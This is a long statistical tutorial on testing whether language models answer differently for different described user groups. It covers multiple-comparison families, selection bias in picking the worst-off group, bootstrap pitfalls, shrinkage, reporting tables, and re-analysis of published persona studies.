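| 6 main hypotheses | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 13 comparisons from the same experiment | 0.0042 | No |
| 41 comparisons in the whole paper | 0.0021 | No |

Gupta and colleagues adopt the family of six. They argue that the family of 41 counts control conditions and a repeat of an earlier test as new claims, which penalizes a study for checking its own work. That objection is fair, but the family of 13 is harder to dismiss. Publishing all three at least lets readers disagree with the choice. An evaluator can avoid the dispute by naming the family in the plan, before anyone knows which choice favours which result.

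The family should include every comparison that could have become a finding. Chandrahas highlighted eight gaps between neighbouring models but corrected for all 36 pairs, because the analysis had tested all 36. Similarly, an evaluator who tries all 108 combinations of group, baseline and treatment of missing answers should correct for all 108, even if they report only the twelve most striking. Bonferroni would be very strict here because the nine versions of each group's shift are nearly identical. The max-t bootstrap handles this well because its resamples reproduce the correlation between those versions.

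Many studies divide their tests into smaller families and correct within each one. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tested 156 pairs of writing styles for each of 16 combinations of model and subject area, and corrected within each set of 156, not across all 2,496 tests. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) corrected for nine tests within each model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used Benjamini-Hochberg within each metric, over families of 24 or 87 comparisons. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, controlled false discoveries within single comparisons of word use but not across subject areas, models and metrics, so they call the broader patterns descriptive.

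Separate families of tests make sense when each supports a separate conclusion, such as a verdict on one model for people who use that model. Correcting within each family doesn't protect a claim drawn from all of them. With 16 independent families, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. A paper that searches all 16 for its headline result therefore needs one more correction. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) defined its families after the fact, and it states that Holm's procedure limits the error rate within each family but not across all its tests.

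That paper and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* also correct their tests but not their intervals, and both disclose this. In the invented example, this would place group A's interval of −4.3 to −0.5, which excludes zero, beside an adjusted p-value of 0.126, which is not significant. An evaluator who corrects the tests should also report simultaneous intervals, or at least label the uncorrected ones.

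The choice of family has the opposite effect under Benjamini-Hochberg, because obvious findings loosen the thresholds for doubtful ones. Suppose the evaluator added twelve descriptions in a language the model barely handles, and all twelve showed very large declines. The family would grow to 24, and the group with a p-value of 0.034 would move from fifth place to seventeenth. Its threshold would rise from 0.0208 to 0.0354, so it would become a finding even though its own results had not changed. Groups that are certain to show a decline should therefore have their own family.

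A smaller family also gives the evaluator more power. *Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) has 19 detailed categories of image-editing problem, some with few cases. It treats differences among them as exploratory and bases its claims on five broader categories. The evaluator could also write down an order of importance for the groups and test them in that order, each at the full 5%, stopping at the first that fails. With the order B, A, D, C, the evaluator finds shifts for groups B and A and stops at group D. Testing in order keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, because a false alarm can occur only if the first group with no true shift passes its own test. If group D had come first, the evaluator would have found nothing.

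### Testing for any difference first

Many textbooks recommend running one overall test for whether any conditions differ before comparing particular ones. Mandujano Reyes recommends the same order for language models, with a repeated-measures analysis of variance as the overall test. This analysis compares the differences between average scores with the noise that remains after allowing for how hard each question is. In the simulation with four equally good models, it gave a false alarm 5.2% of the time.

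Mandujano Reyes then applied the tests to six small open models that scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The overall test found a difference among the models, with a p-value of 0.0005. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. A different, equally defensible statistical model of the same data gave one of these three pairs a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

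The overall test is useful for checking whether descriptions of the user matter at all, but the individual comparisons still need correction. If group B's decline is real and large, the overall test will nearly always find a difference. An evaluator who then tests the other eleven groups without a correction has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and none of those groups has a true shift.

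The overall test is also unnecessary before Holm's procedure or the max-t bootstrap, which limit false alarms without it. Requiring it first can only remove findings. It also addresses a broader question than the evaluator's, since it can detect a difference when one description raises accuracy a little and another lowers it a little, even though neither differs clearly from the baseline.

### The case against correcting

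The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not correct for multiple comparisons, partly because reducing false alarms leads to more missed findings. In the example, the uncorrected interval has an 80% chance of detecting a true decline of 2.7 points, but the Bonferroni interval has only a 47% chance. Detecting a 2-point decline 80% of the time would take about 3,300 questions with Bonferroni, instead of 1,900 without correction. If researchers miss a decline, a group of users gets worse answers and no one investigates, which may well be a more serious mistake than a false alarm.

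Rothman also objected to the assumption behind the 46%, that chance explains everything unless the data show otherwise. He is partly right here, because adding a paragraph about the user changes the prompt, so few descriptions can have exactly zero effect over the whole pool. But if all twelve true shifts were a tenth of a point, the evaluator would find significant declines of two points or more about as often as if the shifts were zero, and the report would be just as misleading.

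Another objection is that the same evidence can lead to a different conclusion depending on what else the evaluator tested. If twelve teams each tested one group against their own baseline, none of them would correct for the others' tests, yet together they would be more likely to produce a false alarm than one team testing all twelve groups against a shared baseline. *The use of complex clinical trials* reports that many authors use this argument to oppose corrections made only because trials share a control group. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a correction should not be required when the treatments are distinct.

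The comparison with twelve teams is convincing when someone asks about one particular group. A charity that wants to know how the model treats the people it serves would have asked about that group whatever the results were, so it can use the ordinary interval. The comparison is much less convincing when the evaluator looks at all twelve results and writes about the ones that stand out, because the chance that something stands out grows with the number of groups. Picking the largest decline also exaggerates its size, and correcting the p-values does not fix this.

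Medical statisticians disagree too about whether and how to correct for multiple comparisons. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) describes opinions ranging from no correction to strict control of the family-wise error rate, which regulators favour for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. It proposes controlling the false discovery rate as a compromise.

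For groups of users, the choice of procedure should depend on whether the evaluator will retest the selected groups on new questions before publishing anything. If so, Benjamini-Hochberg is a good way to select them, because the second study will expose most false alarms. The second study then has to correct for only the four selected groups, which lowers its Bonferroni multiplier from 2.87 to 2.50. If the first study is the only one and the report will name the groups that the model serves worse, Holm's procedure or the max-t bootstrap is safer. On the present data, that report could name group B but not group A.

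## Finding the worst-off group and the largest gap

Group B's decline remains statistically significant after every correction for multiple comparisons, but the true decline is probably smaller than 4.5 points. The evaluator picked out group B because it had the worst result of twelve, and the worst of many results is usually due in part to bad luck. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the opposite case, in which a company adopts the version of a product that did best in a test and then overestimates how well it will do. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Corrected intervals are wide enough to allow for the number of groups, but they are still centred on the exaggerated estimate.

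### How bad the worst of twelve looks by chance

If none of the twelve descriptions has any effect, and the twelve shifts are independent with a standard error of 0.98 points, each shift averages zero, but the lowest of the twelve averages 1.6 points (1.63 standard errors) below zero. The highest averages the same distance above zero, so the gap between the best and worst groups averages 3.2 points.

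Noise from a shared baseline moves all twelve shifts equally, so it can't make one group look worse than another. With the correlation of 0.5 used before, the noise specific to each group has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The worst shift then averages −1.1 points and the gap averages 2.3 points. If the baseline accuracy is a point too high, the worst shift averages −2.1 points, but the gap doesn't change.

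| Groups, all with a true shift of zero | Worst shift, independent | Largest gap, independent | Worst shift, shared baseline | Largest gap, shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 | −1.6 | 3.2 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| 50 | −2.2 | 4.4 | −1.6 | 3.1 |

These gaps are modest because each group has 1,000 questions and every group gets the same questions. If a model were 80% accurate in each of twelve languages, and each language had its own 100 questions, the gap between the best and worst languages would average 13 points.

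The bias is largest when the true shifts are close together. If one group is far worse off than the rest, it will rank worst despite the noise, so its estimate is hardly biased.

Berman and colleagues also distinguish the true shift of the group with the worst measured shift from the worst true shift of any group. Suppose group B has the worst measured shift, −4.5, but its true shift is −3.0, and the worst true shift is another group's, −3.5. The estimate then overstates group B's decline by 1.5 points and the decline of the group that is really worst off by 1.0. The 1.5-point error applies to a claim about group B by name, and the 1.0-point error applies to a claim that some group loses a given number of points.

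### Why an ordinary bootstrap of the largest gap fails

The bootstrap can overstate the largest gap, although it seems a natural choice because the gap's standard error has no convenient formula. Each redraw starts from the observed shifts, which already contain noise, and adds fresh noise of about the same size. With twelve equally served groups and a shared baseline, the observed gap averages 2.3 points and the gap in the redraws averages 2.3 × √2, or 3.2. A typical percentile interval runs from about 2 to 4.5 points, although the true gap is zero.

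The largest gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when all twelve accuracies tie exactly. Practically every redraw therefore has a positive gap, even if the groups' true accuracies are equal, so an interval for the largest gap that excludes zero is no evidence of a difference.

A common fix is to estimate the bias as the average redrawn gap minus the observed gap, and subtract it. Here that removes 0.9 of the 2.3 points. Adding questions doesn't help, because the noise in the data and in the redraws shrinks at the same rate. The theoretical reason, given by Berman and colleagues, is that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for the maximum of several averages when the true averages are tied.

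Extending the sign-flip test to twelve groups gives a valid test of whether the gap is larger than chance would produce:

```
for r from 1 to 10000:
    for each question:
        shuffle its twelve scores among the twelve groups
    gap[r] = highest accuracy - lowest accuracy

p = (1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed gap) / 10001
```

With noise of this size, about 5% of the shuffled gaps exceed 3.2 points. Groups B and C alone are 4.1 points apart, so the descriptions have different effects.

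To find a lower bound on the largest gap, the evaluator can compute simultaneous intervals for all 66 pairs of groups. Each interval extends about 3.27 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference. If the model answers about 92 questions correctly for only one of groups B and C, the interval for their difference is −7.2 to −1.0 points. The largest true gap is therefore at least 1.0 point.

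### Measures of disparity that are too high

The gap is one of several ways to summarize how much a model's accuracy varies between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six of them, including the ratio of the best accuracy to the worst, the largest distance from the average, and the variance between groups. In simulations of 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, all six measures were too high on average. The bias grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. An evaluator who measured disparities across 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that language matters more, even if the true disparities were the same.

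Variance is the easiest of the six to correct, because its bias has a formula:

expected variance between measured accuracies = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

Lum and colleagues subtract the last term and replace negative results with zero. This works for a single estimate but fails inside a bootstrap, because each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Their "double-corrected" estimator therefore subtracts almost twice as much from each redraw. For an accuracy Y on n questions, it subtracts 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n², averaged over the groups.

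They tested all three versions on 100 simulated groups. In half of the settings every group had a true accuracy of 80%, and in the rest the accuracies ran evenly from 10% to 90%. This is how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

| Setting | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
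| Unequal accuracy, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict who earned over $50,000, and compared how often it recognized high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals for the variance across groups excluded zero, but the double-corrected intervals included it. Some groups were tiny, and the oldest made up 0.1% of the test data.

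Lum and colleagues' groups contained different people, so their noise was independent. In the invented example, the right amount to subtract is about 0.5, which is half the average squared standard error of the differences between pairs of groups. The squared standard error of the shifts, about 1.0, also includes the baseline's noise. That noise never added to the variance between groups, so subtracting it could hide a real disparity.

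### Bounds that hold whichever group looks worst

An ordinary confidence bound on the worst group's decline often fails. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026), which is about finding the patients who benefit most from a treatment, shows that when m groups have equal true effects, a one-sided 95% bound for the best-looking group holds only 0.95^m of the time, or 54% for twelve groups.

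Simultaneous bounds avoid this problem because if every group's bound holds, the bound for whichever group the evaluator picks also holds. The max-t interval for group B, −7.3 to −1.7, is therefore valid even though the evaluator chose group B for its bad result. It also implies that the worst-off group, whichever it is, has a true decline of at least 1.7 points.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends the idea to large collections of overlapping groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. Like max-t, its bootstrap sets the bounds from the largest deviation across all groups in each redraw. Estimates for tiny groups vary so much that they would widen the bounds for every group, so the method scales each deviation by the group's size and treats any group below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, more cautiously. The guarantee is for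 large samples. In simulations, the 90% bounds were all correct at once 81% to 87% of the time with 200 observations and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès limit the chance of even one false certificate, because nobody looks at a certified group again, but for flags they limit only the false discovery rate, because a false flag just triggers another look. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and searched for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above the average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

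### Choosing on one half of the questions and testing on the other

An evaluator can also remove the selection bias by using different questions to choose the group and to measure its decline.

1. Before looking at any results, split the questions at random into two halves. Keep questions from the same cluster together.
2. Compute all twelve shifts on the first half and pick the group with the worst one.
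3. Compute that group's shift and its ordinary 95% interval on the second half.
4. Report the second half's result as the estimate, and don't average it with the first.

Suppose group B lost 40 questions and gained 14 in the first half, a shift of −5.2 points, the worst of the twelve groups. In the second half it lost 35 and gained 16, a shift of −3.8 points with an interval from −6.6 to −1.0. The decline is real, but it might be smaller than the 2-point margin.

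Computing the interval on only half the questions multiplies the standard error by √2, which raises the effective multiplier from 1.96 to 2.77, the same as max-t for twelve groups. With twelve groups, splitting therefore gives an interval no narrower than max-t on all the data, and it uses only half the data to pick the group. Its advantage is that the estimate has no selection bias. Splitting also becomes more attractive as the number of groups grows, because its effective multiplier stays at 2.77 while Bonferroni's reaches 3.48 at 100 groups.

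Splitting the data is most useful when the evaluator searches for groups instead of listing them in advance. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches combinations of traits, such as women from rural areas, for groups on which a classifier does unusually badly. The software searches one part of the data and tests the groups it finds on another, correcting for multiple testing only across the groups it tests. Cherian and Candès recommend the same two stages when the number of possible groups is unlimited. A random split should be done only once, because repeating it until the second part confirms the result reintroduces selection bias.

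Cross-fitting swaps the two halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two estimates, which recovers some of the lost precision. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of two treatments with 20 to 100 people in total, cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were nearly equal, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. With twelve groups, a different group may be selected in each half, and the average then doesn't estimate the gap for either group. If more questions are available, it is better to select the group using all 1,000 and then run only the baseline and group B on a new set.

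Some methods adjust for the selection without splitting. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes Guo and He's 2021 method, which moves every other group most of the way towards the selected one before redrawing. Each group moves by a share 1 − n^(r − 0.5) of the distance, where n is the number of questions and r is a setting between 0 and 0.5. With 1,000 questions and r = 0.25, the share is 82%, so group A would move from −2.4 to −4.1. Group A could then easily be the worst group in a redraw, and the amount by which the worst redrawn shift falls below −4.5 estimates the selection bias. The result depends on r, and Berman and colleagues found that bootstrap corrections of this kind were sensitive to such settings.

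Conditional methods instead build an interval from the true shifts that are plausible given that this group came out worst. These intervals can be extremely long when two groups are nearly tied. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives intervals that are close to the ordinary ones when the selected group stands out clearly. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the intervals by adding a little randomness to the selection, and suggests model leaderboards as one use.

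### Shrinking the estimates toward the mean

Shrinkage uses all the questions and corrects every group's estimate, including the worst. It treats the groups' true shifts as draws from a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation that the evaluator estimates from the data. The standard deviation is the spread between groups. Each estimate then moves toward the mean:

shrunk shift = mean + k × (measured shift − mean)

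k = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

If the noise is small compared with the spread, k is close to 1 and the estimate changes little. Suppose the mean shift is −1.5 points, the spread is 1.5 and the standard error is 1.0. Then k is 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 0.69, and group B's shift of −4.5 becomes −1.5 − 0.69 × 3.0, or about −3.6. The standard error falls to √k × 1.0, or about 0.83.

| Group | Measured shift | Shrunk shift | 95% interval after shrinking |
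|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.4 | −2.1 | −3.8 to −0.5 |
| B | −4.5 | −3.6 | −5.2 to −1.9 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.4 to +0.9 |
| D | −1.2 | −1.3 | −2.9 to +0.3 |

If the bell curve is right, the shrunk estimate needs no further correction for selection, because it already accounts for how often a group with a milder true shift would produce a result this bad. The estimate depends heavily on the spread, which twelve groups can determine only roughly. With a spread of 1.0, group B's estimate would be −3.0, and with 2.0 it would be −3.9.

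Group A's interval now excludes zero, although the max-t interval of −5.1 to +0.3 did not. The extra evidence comes from the other groups, because if descriptions lower accuracy by 1.5 points on average, group A's description probably lowers it too. But the average would also be negative if the baseline happened to be too high, and the formula above misses this because it treats each group's noise as independent. Only the 0.7 points of noise specific to each group should count in k, and the uncertainty about the shared baseline should widen every interval. With these corrections, group B's estimate is about −4.0, with an interval from −5.8 to −2.1.

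### What mixed models add and assume

A mixed model does the shrinking and the estimation of the spread in one step, using every answer. A simple version for this example is

log-odds of a right answer = easiness of the question + effect of the description

where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the model treats both the questions and the descriptions as draws from bell curves. It can handle groups with different numbers of questions, and further terms can represent passages or repeated runs. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for accuracy on the wider pool of questions. NIST notes that they need more assumptions than plain averages, though they also provide ways to check some of them.

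The simple version assumes that a description changes the log-odds by the same amount on every question. If a description only makes the model refuse questions about anatomy, that assumption fails, and the interval can be too narrow for claims about new questions. It is safer to bootstrap each group's shift and standard error as usual, then shrink the twelve shifts.

Leaving out a term can also lose the precision gained from pairing. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a term for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error for a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests. In a separate simulation, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero although the data contained some. If it estimated the variation between descriptions as zero, every group would get the same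 estimate, which would hide group B's decline.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute, which adds priors for the mean and the spread. They recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the priors matter most. One of their examples compares coding and reasoning tasks, using a prior that puts the spread at about 0.1 in log-odds, or 1.6 points at 80% accuracy. The measured accuracies were 47% and 84%, and thousands of answers easily overrode the prior, though twenty might not have.

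Luettgau and colleagues also state that a model of this kind needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. This is partly right, since shrinkage pulls in the extreme results that cause false alarms. But shrinkage doesn't limit the family-wise error rate to 5%, and its protection depends on how accurate the assumed bell curve is. Their rule for equivalence is riskier. It treats two models as performing equally if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A group with ten questions has such a wide interval that it would often contain the baseline's, and the rule would then declare the group equally well served only because it had so few questions.

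### Whether shrinkage hides harm to a small group

Shrinkage is strongest for the groups with the least data. Suppose a thirteenth group has only 100 questions, of which it loses 15 and gains 3. Its shift is −12.0 points, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.008. The standard error is 4.1, so k is 0.12 and the shrunk shift is −2.8. After shrinkage, this group looks better served than group B, even though its measured decline is by far the largest.

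That estimate is reasonable if true shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5, because a true shift of −12 would then be seven standard deviations from the mean. But language models sometimes fail one group drastically. In tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude Opus scored about 26 points lower for less educated Iranian users, almost certainly a larger drop than would be plausible under a normal distribution fitted to less affected groups. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can mislead when one option is truly far from the rest.

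On average, though, shrinkage is more accurate. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew samples of 5,000 hospital admissions and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Three shrinkage methods came much closer to the true values than averaging each group separately did, and the improvement was largest in the small groups. Their own method can also use information such as a patient's previous hospital visits, so that it pulls a group toward similar groups instead of toward the overall mean. On speech recognition data, where Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, the same method moved both groups' estimates toward the middle, which made the disparity look smaller.

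Hospital statisticians face the same choice about whether to shrink estimates. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* describes how estimates shrink most for centres with few patients. *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Profiling Models and Applications in End-Stage Kidney Disease Patients* lists two main aims for such comparisons: estimating each provider's performance and flagging the providers that do significantly worse than the norm. Shrinkage works well for estimating performance but can prevent poor performers from being flagged. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate, but argues that they don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval.

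An evaluator should use the unshrunk shift, with an exact test or a simultaneous interval, to decide which groups need attention. The shrunk shift is the better estimate of how large each decline is. For the group with 100 questions, the two shifts differ so much that the evaluator should run the group's description on the other 900 questions before saying how large its decline is.

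## Reporting the results and checking published ones

The evaluator in the invented example has tested twelve descriptions and can now report the results. Readers should be able to redo the main calculations from the results table, so it needs the number of changed answers as well as the shifts. These are the rows for groups A to D, and the full report would list all twelve:

| Group | Questions | Lost | Gained | Shift | 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval | Verdict |
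|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 | 36 | −2.4 | −4.3 to −0.5 | −5.1 to +0.3 | Inconclusive, worth a retest |
| B | 1,000 | 75 | 30 | −4.5 | −6.5 to −2.5 | −7.3 to −1.7 | Decline, possibly smaller than the 2-point margin |
| C | 1,000 | 48 | 44 | −0.4 | −2.3 to +1.5 | −3.1 to +2.3 | Inconclusive |
| D | 1,000 | 52 | 40 | −1.2 | −3.1 to +0.7 | −3.9 to +1.5 | Inconclusive |

The simultaneous intervals come from the max-t bootstrap. The verdicts use them because the evaluator tested all twelve groups and didn't choose one in advance. The ordinary intervals are for readers who were interested in only one group from the start.

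The text about group B could read: "Describing the user as a member of group B lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions from 80.0% to 75.5%, a change of −4.5 points (simultaneous 95% interval −7.3 to −1.7, twelve descriptions tested). This estimate probably overstates the drop, because group B had the worst result of the twelve."

For group A, the evaluator could write that accuracy was 2.4 points lower but that the study neither establishes a decline nor rules one out. "No significant difference" would be worse because many readers take it to mean that the group gets equally good answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which tests whether models reproduce the direction of real differences between groups of people, calls such results "unresolved". It also shows why a table needs both kinds of interval. One model got 61.0% of the directions right, with an interval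 from 52.1% to 69.9%. The interval excludes the 50% expected from guessing, but the table lists the result as "not detected" because its p-value of 0.0089 is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven models. A reader who saw only the interval would conclude that the model did better than guessing.

### What to disclose

| Disclose | Reason | Section that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of the baseline and every description | The choice of baseline can change the sign of a shift | Setting up the comparison |
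| The model version, dates, temperature and number of runs | A provider's update can look like a group difference | Setting up the comparison |
| Refusals and unreadable answers for each group, and how they were scored | They can create or hide a decline | Setting up the comparison |
| Lost and gained questions | They give the standard error and show whether the bootstrap is reliable | Computing the interval, Choosing the interval type |
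| The interval type, the unit redrawn, the number of redraws and the seed | Redrawing related questions separately makes the interval too narrow | Choosing what to resample |
| The number of wordings per group | A result for one wording may not hold for another | Choosing what to resample |
| The margin, and what was fixed before the run | An evaluator can fit a later margin to the result | Deciding whether one group's decline is real |
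| Every comparison made, including unreported ones | False alarms increase with the number of comparisons | Comparing many groups at once |
| How the headline group was chosen | The worst of many results looks worse than it is | Finding the worst-off group |

The evaluator should also publish the table of individual answers, if the benchmark's licence allows it, so that others can correct any mistakes in the analysis.

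A good disclosure can be short. *MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember images, states in two paragraphs that it redrew questions 10,000 times with a fixed seed, keeping the four versions of each question with rotated answer options together, and that the intervals leave out any uncertainty from the model that graded the answers. *MuSeToM* says that its intervals cover the choice of source stories for the three human evaluations it observed, so they don't extend to other people. *Maya a1* states that it did not correct for the ten gaps it examined. With its threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% if the tests are independent, though its minimum effect size lowers this chance.

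### What the software computes by default

None of five common tools produces the whole results table by default.

| Tool | Default output | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy's `bootstrap` | A BCa interval from 9,999 redraws, with each list of scores treated as a separate sample | Set `paired=True` or pass in one list of differences |
| Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework | Accuracy and its standard error for one run | Compute the shift between runs, and turn on clustering for related questions |
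| lm-evaluation-harness | A standard error for each score in one run | Save the individual answers and compare two runs |
| Fairlearn, a library for comparing scores between groups | One score per group with no interval | Request the bootstrap, and handle the pairing separately |
| evalci | A p-value and a bootstrap interval for the average paired difference | Choose the family for the correction |

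Fairlearn can also compute a bootstrap interval for the largest gap between groups. Like any ordinary bootstrap of a largest gap, this interval is biased upward, so it shouldn't be used to test whether the groups differ.

The last tool, evalci, is closest to what a group comparison needs. Chandrahas designed it to read result files from lm-evaluation-harness directly, and checked its results against an established statistics package. But its function for many comparisons tests every pair. A baseline and twelve descriptions make 78 pairs, and the evaluator needs only the twelve that include the baseline. With all 78, Holm's procedure would begin with a threshold of 0.05/78, or about 0.0006, and the group with a p-value of 0.003 would no longer pass. It is better to run the twelve comparisons individually and apply Holm's procedure to those.

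The standard power calculation in evalci also assumes that the two runs are unrelated. It gives a requirement of about 6,500 questions to detect a decline from 80% to 78%, while the paired calculation for the invented example gives about 1,900. The library offers a simulation that allows for correlated answers, which suits a paired design better.

### What papers report, and what readers can recover

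Many papers have reported results without any measure of uncertainty. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey of papers from two leading language-processing venues, which found that authors routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests. Chandrahas also cites a 2020 analysis, which found that many standard test sets were too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers claimed. Both studies are older than most benchmarks in use today, so they don't show how common the problem is now.

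Some recent papers report intervals, but not for the difference in accuracy. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) tested a medical model on 120 questions. The model answered 108 correctly without stored information about the patient and 112 with it. The paper gives an interval for each accuracy but lists the interval for the difference as "not estimated".

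Readers can work out the interval because the paper reports that six answers changed. The net gain was four, so five answers became correct and one became wrong. The standard error is 2.0 points, and the interval for the gain of 3.3 points is about −0.6 to +7.3. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.22. With only six discordant questions, the exact test is more reliable, and the paper was right to use it and to warn that it has low power.

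If a paper gives only the two accuracies, a reader can find the largest possible paired standard error. The model can't have gained more questions than it got wrong at baseline, and subtracting the net change in correct answers from that number gives the most it can have lost. This bound is most useful when the baseline accuracy is high.

Papers may also report two methods that disagree. *TEMPER* (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when maths and science problems have emotional wording, using the same problems in both versions. It reports a paired bootstrap interval and a McNemar test for each model, and notes that the test can be significant while the interval touches zero. A likely reason is that a bootstrap endpoint moves in steps of one problem and can land exactly on zero. The paper instead attributes the disagreement to the McNemar test using only the discordant problems, but the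 other problems add nothing to the bootstrap's estimate either. Such a borderline result is weak evidence whichever method the paper prefers.

### Less educated users and three models from 2024

Poole-Dayan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave worse answers to users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the US. They used the 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They ran their main experiment four times. They compared the answers for each user biography with the answers for a control that had no biography, using a chi-square test, which treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. Symbols in their tables mark p-values below 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

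A threshold of 0.1 is loose for tables this large. One table has 36 cells, covering three models, two question sets and six highly educated users (a man and a woman each from the US, Iran and China). If no biography had any effect, about 3.6 cells would be marked by chance. The table has eight marked cells. Eight or more would occur about 2% of the time if the cells were independent, and more often here because six cells share each control.

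Claude Opus has seven of the eight marks. Four are declines for Iranian users, and three are improvements on TruthfulQA for the American man and both Chinese users. Llama 3 has the other mark and GPT-4 has none, so the table gives no good evidence of a decline in either model for highly educated users.

The tests also seem to have counted repeated answers as separate questions. On TruthfulQA, Claude Opus scored 78.17% with no biography and 80.66% for the American man, and the table marks this rise as p < 0.1. With 817 answers on each side, the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.21. Repeated counting and the lack of pairing distort the p-values in opposite directions, and which effect is larger can't be determined from the published accuracies. With one answer per question, only one of the eight marked differences, the fall from 95.6% to 91.3% on SciQ for the Iranian woman, would survive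 a Bonferroni correction for 36 cells.

The results for less educated users are much stronger. In the matching table, 26 of the 36 cells have marks, including all 18 for SciQ. Claude Opus's SciQ accuracy fell from 95.6% to 79.8% for a less educated Iranian man. Without a biography, it missed about 44 of the 1,000 questions, so with the biography it can have corrected at most 44 answers and got at most 202 newly wrong. The standard error is at most 1.5 points, and the widest possible interval is −18.7 to −12.9. The fall is more than ten standard errors, which is large enough to survive any standard correction for multiple comparisons.

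A separate experiment in the same paper used different biographies for similar users, which makes it possible to check whether the results depend on the wording. These are the SciQ accuracies:

| Model and user | No biography | First set of biographies (man, woman) | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, less educated Iranian | 95.6% | 79.8%, 80.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4, less educated American | 96.2% | 94.1%, 93.7% | 96.2% |
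| Llama 3, highly educated American | 88.7% | 89.1%, 90.2% | 67.4% |

Claude Opus's decline appears with all three biographies. GPT-4's small decline disappears with the second set. Llama 3 did slightly better than the control for two educated Americans and 21 points worse for a third, so something in the third biography other than education must have mattered.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues did well to include a control, write pairs of biographies that differed only in education, and mark improvements as well as declines. Their data show a large decline in Claude Opus for less educated foreign users, but are much less convincing evidence that all three models systematically underperform. The researchers also acknowledge that the biographies they generated contain stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the results. The models date from 2024, so the results can't show how current models treat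 the same users.

### Later tests of user descriptions

Akpinar and colleagues used a better-suited test, McNemar's test, to compare each of six models' answers with and without a persona on five question sets. Personas unrelated to the question usually lowered accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, they cut accuracy by up to 55% relative to the baseline, a loss that would take a model from 60% to 27%. Personas with an interest in the topic raised accuracy for almost all the models on the same questions.

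These results support the finding that a description of the user can change a model's accuracy a great deal. They don't replicate the finding about education and nationality, because the personas differed mainly in their connection to the question. Two kinds of persona, six models and five question sets give 60 comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05 about three would be significant by chance. The largest declines are far too large to be due to chance, but any one small change is weak evidence.

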